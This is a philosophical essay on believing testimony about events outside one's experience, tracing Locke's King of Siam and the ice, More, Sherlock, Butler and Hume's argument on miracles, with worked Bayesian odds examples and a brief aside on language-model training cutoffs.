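# Testimony about events beyond the hearer's experience, from Locke's King of Siam to Hume on miracles

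## The problem and the probability it needs

Most of what people believe about history, distant places or other people's lives comes from what others have said or written. Philosophers call this source of belief testimony, and the epistemology of testimony studies when a hearer has good reason to believe a speaker. One of its older problems concerns reports that clash with everything the hearer has experienced.

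Suppose a farmer has spent his whole life near the equator, and every day he can remember ended in a night of about the same length. A friend he has trusted for thirty years comes home from the far north of Norway and tells him that for weeks in summer the sun never set. The friend has no motive to lie and isn't given to jokes. Either the report is false, because the friend is lying, confused or was fooled, or the farmer is wrong about how the sun behaves. The farmer has to weigh one man's word against thousands of nights of his own experience.

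In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke describes a king of Siam who hears from a Dutch ambassador about ice, which is outside his experience. David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), proposed weighing the chance that the witness speaks falsely against the chance of the event. Hearers can't escape the problem by ignoring what other people tell them. Gelfert (2018) observes in *Testimony* that most philosophers accept that people could know very little without testimony, and Hume himself thought no kind of reasoning was "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from it.

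### What testimony is

The simplest definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* equates testimony with assertion, so to testify that the sun stayed up is to assert that it did. In 1992 the philosopher C. A. J. Coady gave a stricter definition. On his account, the statement must be evidence for what it states, and the speaker must offer it as evidence. The speaker must also have the competence, authority or credentials to state it truly. Finally, the statement must bear on an open question and be addressed to people who need evidence about it.

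Critics have attacked all of these conditions. Elizabeth Fricker and Jennifer Lackey, for instance, reject the demand that testimony must be evidence. Suppose someone the hearer knows to be incompetent on the subject announces that people burst into flames all the time. He gives the hearer no evidence, yet he seems to have testified. Peter Graham's 1997 version avoids this problem by relying on what the speaker intends and believes. The speaker must offer his statement as evidence and intend his audience to think him competent, whether or not he is. Lackey distinguishes two senses of testimony. A speaker testifies by reasonably intending to convey information, but a hearer can also get testimony from an act of communication that he reasonably takes as conveying information, whatever its maker intended. In this second sense, a private diary could be testimony for whoever finds it.

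Here testimony means someone's assertion that something is so, offered to a hearer as a reason to believe it, whether or not it is in fact evidence. Under Coady's stricter definition, the farmer could not say that his friend had testified until he had decided whether his friend's word is any evidence, which is the question he is trying to answer.

### Three kinds of report

Surprising reports are not all surprising in the same way, and it helps to sort them by whose experience they go beyond.

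Some reported events are merely unusual. A friend says she was dealt a full house at poker last night. That happens about once in 700 five-card hands, but the hearer has seen full houses before or can work out from the deck how often to expect one.

Other reports describe events that this hearer has never experienced. The farmer has never seen the midnight sun, so he can't estimate from his own experience how often it occurs. People in northern Norway see it every year and would think his doubts odd.

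Some reported events are unprecedented for everyone. Earman points out in *Hume's Abject Failure* that physicists have observed enormous numbers of protons without verifying a single decay, and they still pay for experiments that look for one. If a laboratory announced a decay tomorrow, nobody anywhere could support the report by citing an earlier verified case.

A hearer can't tell from his own experience whether a reported event is new only to him or new to everyone. The farmer has seen neither a midnight sun nor a decaying proton, so the two are alike in his experience. To learn that northerners regard the midnight sun as ordinary, he has to ask them or somebody who has met them, and their answer is more testimony. Whether an event is new to everyone also changes with time. The midnight sun would have been unprecedented for everyone before anyone had travelled far enough north, and a few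 well-confirmed proton decays would make the next one merely unusual.

### Bayes' theorem in odds form

The farmer needs a way to weigh all those dark nights against a good friend's word. He can use probability theory if he treats belief as a matter of degree. The prior probability is how probable the event is for him before he counts the report, and the posterior probability is how probable it is afterward. He gets from the prior to the posterior using the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of this report if the event happened divided by the chance of the same report if it did not.

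The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 100 makes odds of 1 to 99. To go back, odds of q make a probability of q/(1 + q). Now write H for the event and R for the report, and read the upright bar as "given". Bayes' theorem in its ordinary form is

P(H | R) = P(R | H) × P(H) / P(R)

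and the same formula holds with "not-H" in place of H. Divide the first version by the second, and P(R) cancels:

P(H | R) / P(not-H | R) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(R | H) / P(R | not-H)]

or, in words,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Orloff and Bloom (2022) point out in their MIT lecture notes, *Bayesian Updating*, that the practical gain is not having to calculate P(R), the overall chance of hearing such a report.

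Suppose the prior is 1 in 100 and the report is 20 times as likely if the event happened as if it did not. The prior odds are 1 to 99, the posterior odds are 20 to 99, and the posterior probability is 20/119, about 17%.

Suppose there are 10,000 occasions like this one, and the event happens on 100 of them. If the witness reports the event one time in five when it happens, those 100 occasions produce 20 true reports. If he reports it one time in a hundred when it doesn't happen, the other 9,900 produce 99 false ones. The hearer has one of these 119 reports, and the probability that it is true is 20/119, or about 17%. A more talkative witness, who reports the event four times in five when it happens and four times in a hundred when it doesn't, would produce 80 true reports and 396 false ones. The probability is still about 17%, because for an event this rare it depends only on the ratio of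 the two reporting rates, which is 20 to 1 for both witnesses.

A report can be strong evidence for an event and still leave it improbable. Orloff and Bloom show the same thing with a screening test for a disease that 0.5% of people have. The test catches 99% of the sick and wrongly flags 2% of the healthy. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by about 50, but that only raises them to about 1 to 4, so the patient is still probably healthy.

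The bottom half of the likelihood ratio is easy to forget. In another of Orloff and Bloom's examples, two people leave blood at the scene of a crime. One has type O, like 60% of the local population, and the other has type AB, like 1%. A suspect called Oliver has type O, but the blood is weak evidence that he was not there, even though his type matches. If he was there, the chance of finding this pair of types is the chance that the other person had AB, or 1%. If two strangers were there, the chance is 2 × 0.6 × 0.01, or 1.2%, so the ratio is 0.83. Likewise, a story that fits an event perfectly gives the hearer no reason to believe in the event if he was just as likely to hear the story if the event had not happened.

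In ordinary English "likelihood" means probability, but statisticians use it for the chance of the evidence given the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* calls this usage unfortunate but by now unavoidable. In this sense, the likelihood of the midnight sun is the chance that the friend would tell this story if it were true. The posterior is the probability of the midnight sun given the story.

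The formula does not supply the prior, which strongly affects the result. The table gives the posterior probability for a few priors.

| Prior probability | Likelihood ratio 20 | Likelihood ratio 1,000 | Likelihood ratio 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 69% | 99.1% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 9% | 91% |

The hearer can calculate his prior for a full house from the deck. The farmer has nothing like a deck, and it isn't obvious whether thousands of dark nights near the equator should give him a prior of 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 or much lower for a sunlit night in Norway. People who reason with Bayes' theorem disagree about how much freedom he has in choosing it. According to Earman, subjectivists allow any prior that obeys the axioms of probability, while objectivists want further constraints. Whichever side is right, no witness could change the farmer's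 mind if his prior were exactly zero, because his prior odds would be zero, and zero times any finite likelihood ratio is still zero.

A standard argument that a hearer's confidence should obey this arithmetic appeals to betting. If a person's degrees of belief break the axioms of probability, a bookmaker can offer him a set of bets that he considers individually fair but that together lose him money whatever happens. Earman finds an early form of this argument in Thomas Bayes's own essay.

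Locke and Hume wrote without Bayes's theorem. Bayes's essay came out in 1763, and according to Earman it does not contain the theorem, which later writers devised and named after Bayes. Later sections still use the theorem to test Locke's and Hume's claims. Earman thinks this is fair, partly because Hume himself endorsed the complaint that Locke and others had been too brief about probability.

### Training cutoffs

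The farmer's question now also applies to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude. A model learns to produce text from a large collection of writing, and the date after which that training data contain little or nothing is its training cutoff. The developer then releases the model, and people use it for months or years. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), the vast majority of developers leave a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) unchanged after release, so its stored knowledge, meaning what it can state from training alone, does not change either. More training is possible, but it can be impractical for a large model, and it risks what *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes as catastrophic forgetting, in which new data impair what the model had learned before. Meanwhile elections happen, prices change and companies release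 new products. In June 2026 Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* still listed Claude Opus 3, trained on data up to August 2023, almost three years earlier.

A single date makes the cutoff sound sharper than it is. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data run through July 2025, but that the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable" only through January of that year. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving the code that language models write, reports stated cutoffs ranging from June 2024, for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to June 2026, for Anthropic's current models. The reviewers found no stated cutoff for DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the cutoff directly. They assembled 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026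 and had models answer without consulting any documents. They then fitted each model's monthly scores with a curve that starts high, falls in a straight line and levels off low. The start and end of the fall mark the start and end of the cutoff, and these dates differ from model to model.

Suppose a user tells such a model about something that happened last month, a period its training doesn't cover. The event may have been widely reported, but it is unprecedented for this hearer, much as the midnight sun was for the farmer. Either the user is wrong or the model's picture of the world is out of date. If the model has a search tool, it can look for confirmation, but it will only find more written reports.

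## Locke's King of Siam and the Dutch ambassador

Locke discusses the king of Siam as part of a broader question about what people should go by when they can't be certain. In Book IV of the *Essay*, he keeps the word "knowledge" for what a person can perceive to be so, as a geometer does when he follows a proof from step to step. People can rarely do this in everyday life. Locke remarks that someone who wouldn't eat until he had proved that his food would nourish him would starve. For everything else people need probability, which Locke defines as likeliness to be true, and many of them need it even in geometry. A man who has never studied the proof that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles may believe the theorem because a mathematician he trusts told him so. His belief is only probable, even though the mathematician knows the theorem.

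### The two grounds of probability

Locke thinks a claim can be probable because it agrees with the hearer's own knowledge, observation and experience, or because other people testify to what they have observed and experienced. He lists six things to consider about testimony: the number of witnesses, their integrity, their skill, the author's purpose if the testimony comes from a book, the consistency of the account's parts and circumstances, and any contrary testimony.

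Locke also warns against hearsay. English courts, he says, accept an attested copy of a record but refuse a copy of a copy. In the same way, a credible man's report of what he knows is good proof, but a second man's repetition of it is weaker. If hundreds of later writers cite a single witness, they add nothing to his testimony, and some of them will have misquoted him.

When testimony agrees with common experience, Locke finds it easy to say how firmly to believe it. If all the English people who mention it say that it froze in England last winter, he thinks a man could doubt it almost as little as he doubts that seven and four are eleven. Locke calls this degree of belief assurance, and he calls the slightly weaker belief in things that are usually so confidence. For example, most people prefer their own advantage to the public's, so he is confident that Tiberius did if every historian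 of Tiberius says so. When experience has no bearing either way, as on whether a general named Julius Caesar once beat another named Pompey, he thinks good witnesses are enough. He finds it difficult to say how firmly to believe witnesses who contradict common experience.

### Walking on ice

Locke uses the example of a man walking on ice. Someone who sees this himself has knowledge of it. Someone who only hears that a man in England walked on frozen water during a sharp winter will be inclined to believe it, because it fits what usually happens there, unless something about the report looks suspicious. For a person born in the tropics who has never seen or heard of such a thing, Locke writes, "the whole probability relies on testimony", and he will believe the story more or less readily depending on how many people tell him, how credible they are and whether they have any interest in deceiving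 him. If a man's own experience "has always been quite contrary", even a witness of spotless reputation will hardly persuade him.

Locke's example of this last hearer is the king of Siam, who was curious about Holland. The Dutch ambassador told him, among other things, that the water there sometimes grew so hard in cold weather that men walked on it, and that it would bear an elephant. The king answered that he had believed the ambassador's strange stories so far because he took him for "a sober fair man", but "now I am sure you lie".

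The ambassador does well on most of Locke's tests. The king vouches for his integrity, and nobody at court testifies against him. The ambassador also needs no special skill to notice whether people walk on canals in his own country. His one weakness is that he is the only witness. The king's own experience is therefore almost his only reason for rejecting the story.

The king is hard to distinguish from the ordinary hearer in the tropics. Neither man has seen ice or heard of it, and both have seen a great deal of liquid water. Locke treats the tropical hearer as having no relevant experience and the king as having experience against the report, but the same life could fit either description. Every river the king has seen counts against the ambassador if we describe his experience simply as experience of water. But if we describe it as experience of water in hot weather, those rivers have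 little bearing on a Dutch winter, and the ambassador did tell him that the water hardened only in the cold. Locke doesn't choose between these descriptions. Hume later emphasized the difference in his own version, about an Indian prince.

It is doubtful that the conversation ever took place. Locke names neither the king nor the ambassador and gives no source, and no earlier record of the exchange seems to be known. Earman calls the tale "possibly apocryphal". But the setting is realistic. According to *The Dutch in Ayutthaya*, King Ekathotsarot let the Dutch company open its first trading post in the Siamese capital in 1608. Siam's first diplomatic mission to the Netherlands, the subject of Dresscher's *The 1608 Siamese mission* (2024), dates from the same year. If those envoys stayed through a hard winter, a later king could have asked his own subjects about the ice.

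### Did Locke think the king was right?

Locke could be telling the story to show how people ought to reason or just to show how they react, and his wording gives evidence for both.

Locke gives the ice example straight after stating a rule: if the mind "will proceed rationally", it "ought to examine all the grounds of probability" and then believe more or less firmly depending on how far one side outweighs the other. He begins the next chapter by calling these grounds the measure by which degrees of assent "are, or ought to be regulated". He also refuses to count the mere opinion of people one thinks well of as a true ground of probability, although he admits that people rely on it more than on anything else. If it were, he says, men would have reason to be Catholics in Spain and Protestants in England. Had Locke only wanted to describe how people form beliefs, he would have put the opinion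 of others at the top of his list.

In the ice passage, Locke describes what people will believe and never uses the word "ought". The story "is like to find more or less belief" in the tropics, an excellent witness "will scarce be able to find belief" with a man like the king, and the ambassador's embarrassment "happened". In the next chapter, Locke writes as though evidence acted on the mind by itself. He says that good testimony with nothing against it leaves people no more freedom to disbelieve than a proof does, and that opposing arguments "are fitted to produce in the mind" responses such as belief, doubt and distrust. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in his modern-English version of the *Essay* (2004), says the ice passage brings out "the element of subjectivity" in judgments of probability, since two people with different pasts are evaluating the same report.

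These readings are compatible. Locke's rule applies to everyone, and the ice example shows that people with different experiences will get different results from it. Even so, two of Locke's other remarks suggest that the king's answer went too far. Locke reserves assurance for cases in which a man's own constant experience agrees with the general consent of everyone else, as far as anyone can find out. The king had the constant experience, but a Dutchman had just told him that people elsewhere see something different. Locke also warns that in matters of probability a person can't always be sure that no unseen evidence would outweigh the evidence he has. By these standards the king could reasonably doubt the ambassador, even strongly, but he had no right to be "sure". This is an inference from Locke's principles, since Locke doesn't apply either remark to the king.

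### Two revisions at once

Locke didn't think anyone could say exactly how much the king should have doubted. He wrote that observations, circumstances and witnesses vary too much to allow precise rules for degrees of assent. Earman thinks Locke could hardly have said anything else without the probability calculus.

In his reply, the king judges both the claim about ice and the ambassador. Until then he believed that water is always soft and that the ambassador was honest. He cannot keep both beliefs after hearing the story, so he gives up his belief in the ambassador's honesty. He judges the witness's honesty partly by what the witness has just told him, whereas Locke's list of tests might suggest that a hearer first settles how honest the witness is and then weighs the result against experience.

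An example with invented numbers shows how the two judgments depend on each other. Suppose that before hearing the story, the king puts the probability that ice exists at 1 in 100,000 and is 95% confident that the ambassador is honest. An honest ambassador will mention ice half the time if it exists and never if it doesn't. A dishonest one will tell the story 1 time in 100, whether or not ice exists. Imagine a billion such ambassadors, each with his own king. The table shows how many of them tell the story, first with this starting probability for ice and then with one of 1 in 1,000.

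| Ambassador and ice | Tellers if ice starts at 1 in 100,000 | Tellers if ice starts at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, ice exists | 4,750 | 475,000 |
| Honest, no ice | 0 | 0 |
| Dishonest, ice exists | 5 | 500 |
| Dishonest, no ice | 499,995 | 499,500 |
| All who tell the story | 504,750 | 975,000 |

If the king puts the chance that ice exists at 1 in 100,000, hearing the ambassador describe frozen water should raise his suspicion that the man is dishonest from 5% to about 99%. By his reckoning, an honest man tells the story only if ice exists, and even then only half the time, so the chance of hearing it from an honest man is 1 in 200,000. A dishonest man tells it 1 time in 100, which is 2,000 times as often, and this outweighs the king's initial odds of 19 to 1 in favour of honesty.

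The same story should also make the king think ice is more likely to exist. Of the 504,750 people who tell it, 4,755 live in a world with ice, so the probability of ice rises from 0.001% to about 0.9%. That is still low, but it is more than 900 times what it was. The king's reply, "Now I am sure you lie," is a fair summary of what he should think about the ambassador, but it leaves out what he has learned about ice.

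The omission would matter if a second Dutchman, unconnected with the first, came to court and told the same story. If the same figures applied to him, the probability of ice would rise to about 90%. The probability that the first ambassador had been honest, which had fallen to about 1%, would also rise to about 90%. A king who had given ice a probability of zero would keep it at zero and conclude that both men were lying.

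If the king initially gives ice a probability of 1 in 1,000, the story leaves him close to undecided. He then gives a probability of 48.8% to ice and 48.7% to the ambassador's honesty. These figures are nearly equal because an honest ambassador who tells this story must be right. They differ only because 500 liars in the table describe ice without knowing that it exists. So two kings who initially trust the ambassador equally, hear the same story and follow the same rule can still disagree, with one nearly certain that the ambassador is lying and the other unable to decide. They differ only in how improbable they thought ice was beforehand, which Locke's account doesn't determine.

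The calculation also leaves no room for honest mistakes, which Locke's test of skill is meant to catch. If an honest man would wrongly tell the story 1 time in 10,000 when there is no ice, the first king should put the chance of a lie at about 83% and of an honest mistake at about 16%, while ice stays just under 1%. He would then have much less reason to call the ambassador a liar, but hardly any more reason to believe in ice. Mistakes are a minor worry here, since it's hard to see how a Dutchman could be wrong about whether his neighbours walk on the canals.

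How often a liar would tell this particular story matters much more. A liar at a foreign court presumably wants people to believe him, and a claim that water turns hard is a poor choice of lie for a king who has only seen it liquid. If a dishonest ambassador would tell this story only 1 time in 10,000, even the king who initially gave ice a probability of 1 in 100,000 ends at about 49%. Making the lie a hundred times rarer has practically the same effect as making ice a hundred times more probable at the start.

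The king's new opinion of the ambassador also affects whether he should believe what he heard earlier. He says he believed the other strange things about Holland because he trusted the man who told them. If he no longer trusts the ambassador, he has lost his reason for believing them and ought to reconsider the whole conversation.

### Locke's exception for miracles

Locke generally thinks that the strangeness of an event counts against a report of it, but he makes an exception for miracles. If a supernatural event suits the purposes of a God who can change the course of nature, he writes, it may be "the fitter to procure belief" the further it departs from ordinary observation. Miracles with good witnesses are credible themselves and make other truths that need support more credible.

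Locke still requires the testimony to be fair, but he no longer counts common experience against it. He seems to reason that experience teaches people what happens when God leaves nature alone, but not much about what God would do to mark out a messenger. An everyday event, such as a rain shower in April, would be useless for that purpose because nobody would take it for a sign. Suppose a hearer thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that God wanted to give a sign on a certain occasion, and a 1 in 10 chance that such a sign would be to raise a dead man. His prior probability for the resurrection is then at least 1 in 100, no matter how many other people have died and not been raised.

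The exception doesn't cover the ambassador's report, because the freezing of Dutch canals isn't a sign of anything. Oddly, then, by Locke's rules the king of Siam might have had better reason to believe a missionary's report of a miracle than the ambassador's true report of frozen canals.

This argument depends on the two figures of 1 in 10, and Locke doesn't explain how a hearer could arrive at them. He believed he could demonstrate God's existence, but God's existence doesn't imply that God wanted a sign in a particular place on a particular day. If the hearer gets that idea from the religion the miracle is supposed to confirm, he is using the religion as evidence for itself. Witnesses who expect God to send a sign are more likely to think they have seen one, or to invent one, so the expectation that raises the prior probability of the miracle also raises the chance of a false report.

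Locke does set one limit, saying that a person's faith in a revelation can rationally be no stronger than his evidence that it really is one. If that evidence is only probable, his belief should be no more than probable too. Earman still thinks Locke dropped his usual caution where he needed it most. Hume, who had read the *Essay*, later argued that common experience counts against miracles as much as it does against anything else.

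### The example before Hume

Thomas More, the English statesman, used a very similar example more than a century and a half before Locke, in his *Dialogue Concerning Tyndale*, which Thomas More Studies lists as *The Dialogue Concerning Heresies* and dates to 1529. More is defending miracles to a visitor called the Messenger, who argues that reason and nature are more trustworthy than any number of human witnesses, and that both show miracles to be impossible. More asks him to imagine a man from India who has never left his country and has seen only black people. The man might conclude that it is against nature for anyone to be white. More asks who would be in the wrong if the man then decided that everyone who told him otherwise was lying.

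The Messenger answers that neither reason nor nature told the man any such thing. The man had merely never seen a white person, he says, and with some learning would have understood that hot countries make people black and cold ones make them white. More first replies that the man generalized from the people he had met to everyone, just as the Messenger does when he concludes that all human beings are rational. If anything, More adds, the man of India has the better argument, since he has never met an exception to his rule and the Messenger has met many fools.

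More's other reply is that the man would have to learn astronomy to understand how the sun's course makes his country hot, and he could never do that if he refused to believe whatever seemed impossible to him. Astronomers would tell him that the earth hangs in the air and that people on the far side walk with their feet towards his. Lactantius, an early Christian writer whom More considers wise and learned, had laughed at that idea, but sailors had since gone round the world. The Messenger wants the man to correct his experience by learning, but the man can't learn without first trusting what other people tell him.

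More then tells the Messenger that a friend once described men drawing a piece of silver less than a foot long through holes in an iron plate until it was many yards long. More says he took this for a joke. The Messenger agrees that it must have been one, and says he wouldn't believe it from ten thousand witnesses. More then promises him two witnesses he will trust completely, "your own two eyen", because he can see it done in London. The Messenger gives way about the silver but not about miracles, because he thinks drawing silver is strange but possible, while miracles are impossible. More replies that, short of a plain contradiction, the Messenger can't tell what is possible from what isn't, as his mistake about the silver shows. A man who believes no one about things he thinks impossible will therefore also reject many things that are possible.

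This is a good argument against the Messenger's confidence, and equally against the king of Siam's. It is a weak argument for any particular miracle, because someone who has learned that his sense of the impossible is unreliable should listen to witnesses more carefully but must still decide which of them are telling the truth. More concedes as much when he says that a man can also be "too light in belief".

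Thomas Sherlock brought Locke's story into the English dispute over miracles in his answer to Thomas Woolston. Woolston had attacked the miracles of Jesus in a series of pamphlets from 1727 to 1729, and died in prison after a conviction for blasphemy. Sherlock's *Tryal of the Witnesses of the Resurrection of Jesus*, which Earman dates to 1728 and reprints from an edition of 1729, is an imaginary trial in which the Apostles are accused of giving false evidence. The prosecutor asks what evidence could be enough for an event contrary to the order of nature. The defence replies that by this rule a man from a warm climate ought never to believe, on any evidence, that rivers freeze, even though anyone with working senses can see a frozen river and is therefore a good witness to one.

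Sherlock distinguishes whether people can observe an event from whether a hearer will believe them. His second example is a stone that rolls uphill by itself. Anyone who can see a stone roll down can see one roll up, however strange that would be. If a hearer rejects the report, Sherlock says, his preconceived opinion has outweighed the witness's credit. This refutes the prosecutor's claim that no evidence could ever be enough, but it doesn't show that the Apostles' evidence was enough. Sherlock also assumes honesty when he has "an hundred honest Witnesses" tell the man about ice. If the king of Siam had known for certain that the ambassador was honest, then on the figures above he should have accepted the ice at once. But the story itself gave him a reason to doubt the ambassador's honesty.

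Peter Annet answered Sherlock in a pamphlet published anonymously in 1744. According to Earman, he repeated Woolston's charge that the Gospel stories are full of inconsistencies and absurdities. In Locke's terms, Annet was testing the testimony for consistency, which a hearer can do whatever he believes about the order of nature.

A sceptic can also answer the ice example directly, by pointing out that a man who doubts that rivers freeze can travel north in winter and look. More settled the question of the silver this way, and nobody can do the same for the resurrection. This difference matters even to a hearer who never makes the journey, because a liar runs a risk when he tells a story that his hearer can check. He will therefore tell it less often, and the figures above show how much that can help an honest speaker. The king had to answer the ambassador without leaving Siam, but he could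 have reflected that other Dutchmen would come and that he could ask them about the ice.

Joseph Butler, later Bishop of Durham, published *The Analogy of Religion*, his defence of religion, in 1736 (*Joseph Butler*). His version of the story concerns a prince in a warm climate who has only ever seen liquid water and concludes that it never becomes hard. In the abridgement on CCEL, an online library of Christian writings, the prince illustrates how limited observation can lead a person to a conclusion that is fair by analogy but false. Sherlock needs the prosecutor's rule against ice to be absurd, while Butler can allow that the prince reasoned properly from the little he had seen. The calculation for the king supports Butler's view up to a point. If 1 in 100,000 was a reasonable prior for ice, the king made no mistake in thinking the ambassador a liar, even though the ambassador was telling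 the truth.

Defenders of miracles may have done themselves more harm than good with this example. Bitzer (1998), in *The "Indian Prince" in Miracle Arguments of Hume and His Predecessors*, follows it from Locke to Richard Price, the minister and mathematician who later answered Hume. He argues that the defenders wanted to weaken the authority of uniform experience and strengthen testimony, but undermined their own case with arguments more sceptical than Hume's. A king who finally sees a frozen river concludes that he was wrong about water, and he has no reason to call the ice a miracle. Likewise, if experience is too narrow to show what nature can't do, a Christian who accepts that the resurrection happened may be accepting something that nature does very rarely, rather than a sign from God.

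## Hume's argument for weighing the witness against the event

Locke had exempted miracles from his rule that common experience counts against a strange report. Hume wanted to end the exemption with one argument that would apply to every miracle story. His essay "Of Miracles", Section 10 of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748, reprinted 1910), opens with the argument he took as his model. John Tillotson, an Archbishop of Canterbury, had attacked the Catholic doctrine that the bread and wine of communion become the body and blood of Christ. He argued that the doctrine rests on the testimony of the Apostles, who relied on their senses, and that this testimony has grown weaker in passing from one person to the next. A worshipper has the stronger evidence of his own senses that the bread is still bread, and Tillotson concluded that the weaker evidence can't defeat it.

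Hume later told George Campbell, a minister who had written a book against him, that his own version came to him in the 1730s at La Flèche in France, while a Jesuit was telling him about a miracle in the convent there. The Jesuit objected that the argument must be unsound, because it worked just as well against the Gospels, and Hume "thought proper to admit" this as a sufficient answer. According to Earman, Hume sent an early draft to his cousin Henry Home in 1737 but left it out of his *Treatise of Human Nature* for fear of giving offence. In Part 1 of the version he published in 1748, Hume asks how good the testimony for a miracle would have to be, and in Part 2 he asks how good it has been.

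### The premises of Part 1

Part 1 comes down to six steps.

1. A wise person proportions his belief to the evidence, and on matters of fact the evidence is experience.
2. Testimony is evidence because experience shows that what witnesses report usually happened.
3. The more unusual an event is, the less a report of it supports it.
4. A law of nature rests on uniform experience, and uniform experience amounts to a proof.
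5. A miracle violates a law of nature, so there is a proof against every miracle.
6. If the testimony for a miracle also amounts to a proof, the hearer has proof against proof. The stronger one wins, but it supports its conclusion less firmly than it would have done unopposed.

Hume first distinguishes proofs from probabilities. A proof is an argument from experience without exceptions, and elsewhere in the *Enquiry* he says that proofs "leave no room for doubt or opposition". An argument from mixed experience is only a probability. For example, someone who expects better weather in a week of June than in a week of December reasons well, although he will sometimes be wrong. A hundred cases on one side and fifty on the other justify a doubtful expectation, and a hundred against one justify a fairly strong one.

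Hume can't mean this strictly, since in the sixth step one proof opposes another. In a 1761 letter to the Scottish minister Hugh Blair, he explained that proofs come in degrees and that a weaker one gives way to a stronger. Millican, in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, adds that enough probabilities pointing the same way should also outweigh a proof. If so, the difference between a proof and a strong probability is less sharp than Hume first suggests.

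In his second step, which Price and others rejected, Hume gives testimony no authority of its own. He says hearers trust witnesses because they have found that people mostly remember what happened, prefer to tell the truth and feel ashamed when caught lying. It follows, in the third step, that when a witness reports something rare, the hearer's experience of honest witnesses supports the report, while his experience of the world counts against it. Hume cites a Roman saying, "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato". He also cites an Indian prince, his version of the king of Siam, who he thinks was right to doubt the first reports of frost.

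Miracles differ from these cases because nobody's experience includes an exception. When a healthy man suddenly drops dead, the event is unusual, but people have seen it happen. Hume says that nobody has observed a dead man come to life "in any age or country". His fuller definition, in a footnote, requires that a deity or some other invisible agent caused the violation. The size of the event doesn't matter. A feather that rises when the wind is slightly too weak to lift it would be as real a miracle as a house that rises into the air. Earman points out that the argument of Part 1 doesn't depend on the supernatural cause. Witnesses to a resurrection typically testify that a dead man is alive again, and uniform experience counts against that claim whatever the cause.

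### The maxim and its second half

These steps lead Hume to his maxim that testimony can't establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact, which it endeavors to establish". When someone tells him that a dead man has returned to life, he asks whether it is more probable that the speaker is lying or mistaken, or that the event happened. He then rejects whichever possibility would be "the greater miracle".

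People who quote the maxim often leave out its second half. Hume says that even when the testimony's falsehood would be a greater miracle than the event, there is "a mutual destruction of arguments", and the hearer should be only as confident as the force left "after deducting the inferior" warrants.

Earman objects that this counts the same evidence twice. Suppose a hearer begins with odds of 1,000 to 1 against an event and then hears testimony that is 4,000 times as likely if the event happened as if it didn't. His odds are now 4 to 1 in favour, a probability of 80%. That figure already takes into account everything in his experience that counts against the event, so if he lowers it because the event is so unusual, he counts that experience again.

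The sixth step contains only one contest, and Hume may be describing it again, although the words "even in that case" suggest a further deduction. On this reading, the hearer uses the first half of the maxim to decide which side to take and the second half to decide how firmly to take it. In the example, he would believe in the event with the confidence that suits odds of 4 to 1, rather than the near certainty that such good testimony would give him about an everyday event.

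On this reading Hume does not count twice, but he is still wrong to measure what remains by subtraction. He tells the reader to deduct the smaller number of cases from the greater. A hundred cases against fifty leave fifty, and so do 1,050 against 1,000, although one side is twice as strong in the first comparison and the two are almost equal in the second. The hearer needs the ratio, and Hume's own verdicts on a hundred against fifty and a hundred against one fit a ratio at least as well as subtraction.

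### Part 2: how good the testimony has been

In Part 1, Hume supposed that the testimony for a miracle might amount to a proof. At the start of Part 2, he says this was far too generous and gives four reasons.

First, Hume says that no miracle in history has had enough witnesses of good sense, education and integrity, with reputations to lose, who reported an event so public and in so well known a place that people would certainly have exposed a lie.

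His second reason is that people enjoy surprise and wonder. They readily dismiss a story that is somewhat unlikely, but a completely absurd one gives them so much pleasure that they believe it or at least pass it on. Hume compares this with gossip in country towns, where neighbours start talking of marriage as soon as two young people of equal rank have met twice. Sensible people wait for confirmation before believing such news. Religion adds stronger motives. A believer may imagine what he reports, or lie for the sake of a holy cause, and he may be flattered to be seen as a prophet.

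Third, Hume says that miracles abound mainly among "ignorant and barbarous nations" and become rarer in a people's histories as learning spreads. His example is Alexander, a false prophet who began his career in Paphlagonia, where, according to the satirist Lucian, people would believe anything. Alexander's fame grew until Marcus Aurelius trusted his prophecies about a military expedition. Hume's contempt for the Paphlagonians adds nothing to the argument, but he makes the good point that a story that starts where nobody can refute it can reach educated people far away who cannot investigate it.

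These three reasons all concern the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that someone would report a miracle if none had happened. Hume argues that people make false reports of miracles so often that one more report gives a hearer very little evidence.

Hume's fourth reason concerns rival religions. He assumes that the religions of ancient Rome, Turkey, Siam and China can't all be true, and that each religion's miracles are meant to establish it. A miracle that supports one therefore counts against the others and their miracles. He compares the hearer to a judge who hears two witnesses accuse a man of a crime and two others swear that he was two hundred leagues away at the time.

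Millican thinks it is technically wrong to say that miracle stories from different religions disconfirm each other in this way. The judge's witnesses contradict each other directly, whereas a cure in Alexandria and a cure in Paris could both have happened. The stories do conflict if Hume adds that a religion's miracle happened only if that religion is true, but how much a rival's report matters then depends on how strong the reports are. Suppose a hearer gives each of two rival religions a 1% chance of being true, and each has a miracle report that is 10 times as likely if its miracle happened as if it didn't. The first report raises the first religion's probability to 9.2%, and the rival's report lowers it only to 8.5%. If each report is instead 10,000 times as likely if its miracle happened, the first religion's probability rises to 99% and then falls to just under 50%. By then the hearer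 is almost certain that a miracle has happened but can't tell which religion's it was. The rival's report matters most when the first would otherwise be convincing, and it never makes miracles in general less credible.

Millican finds a better argument in the same facts. If the religions are incompatible, most of the miracle stories told to support them must be false, so people evidently tell such stories very often when no miracle has happened.

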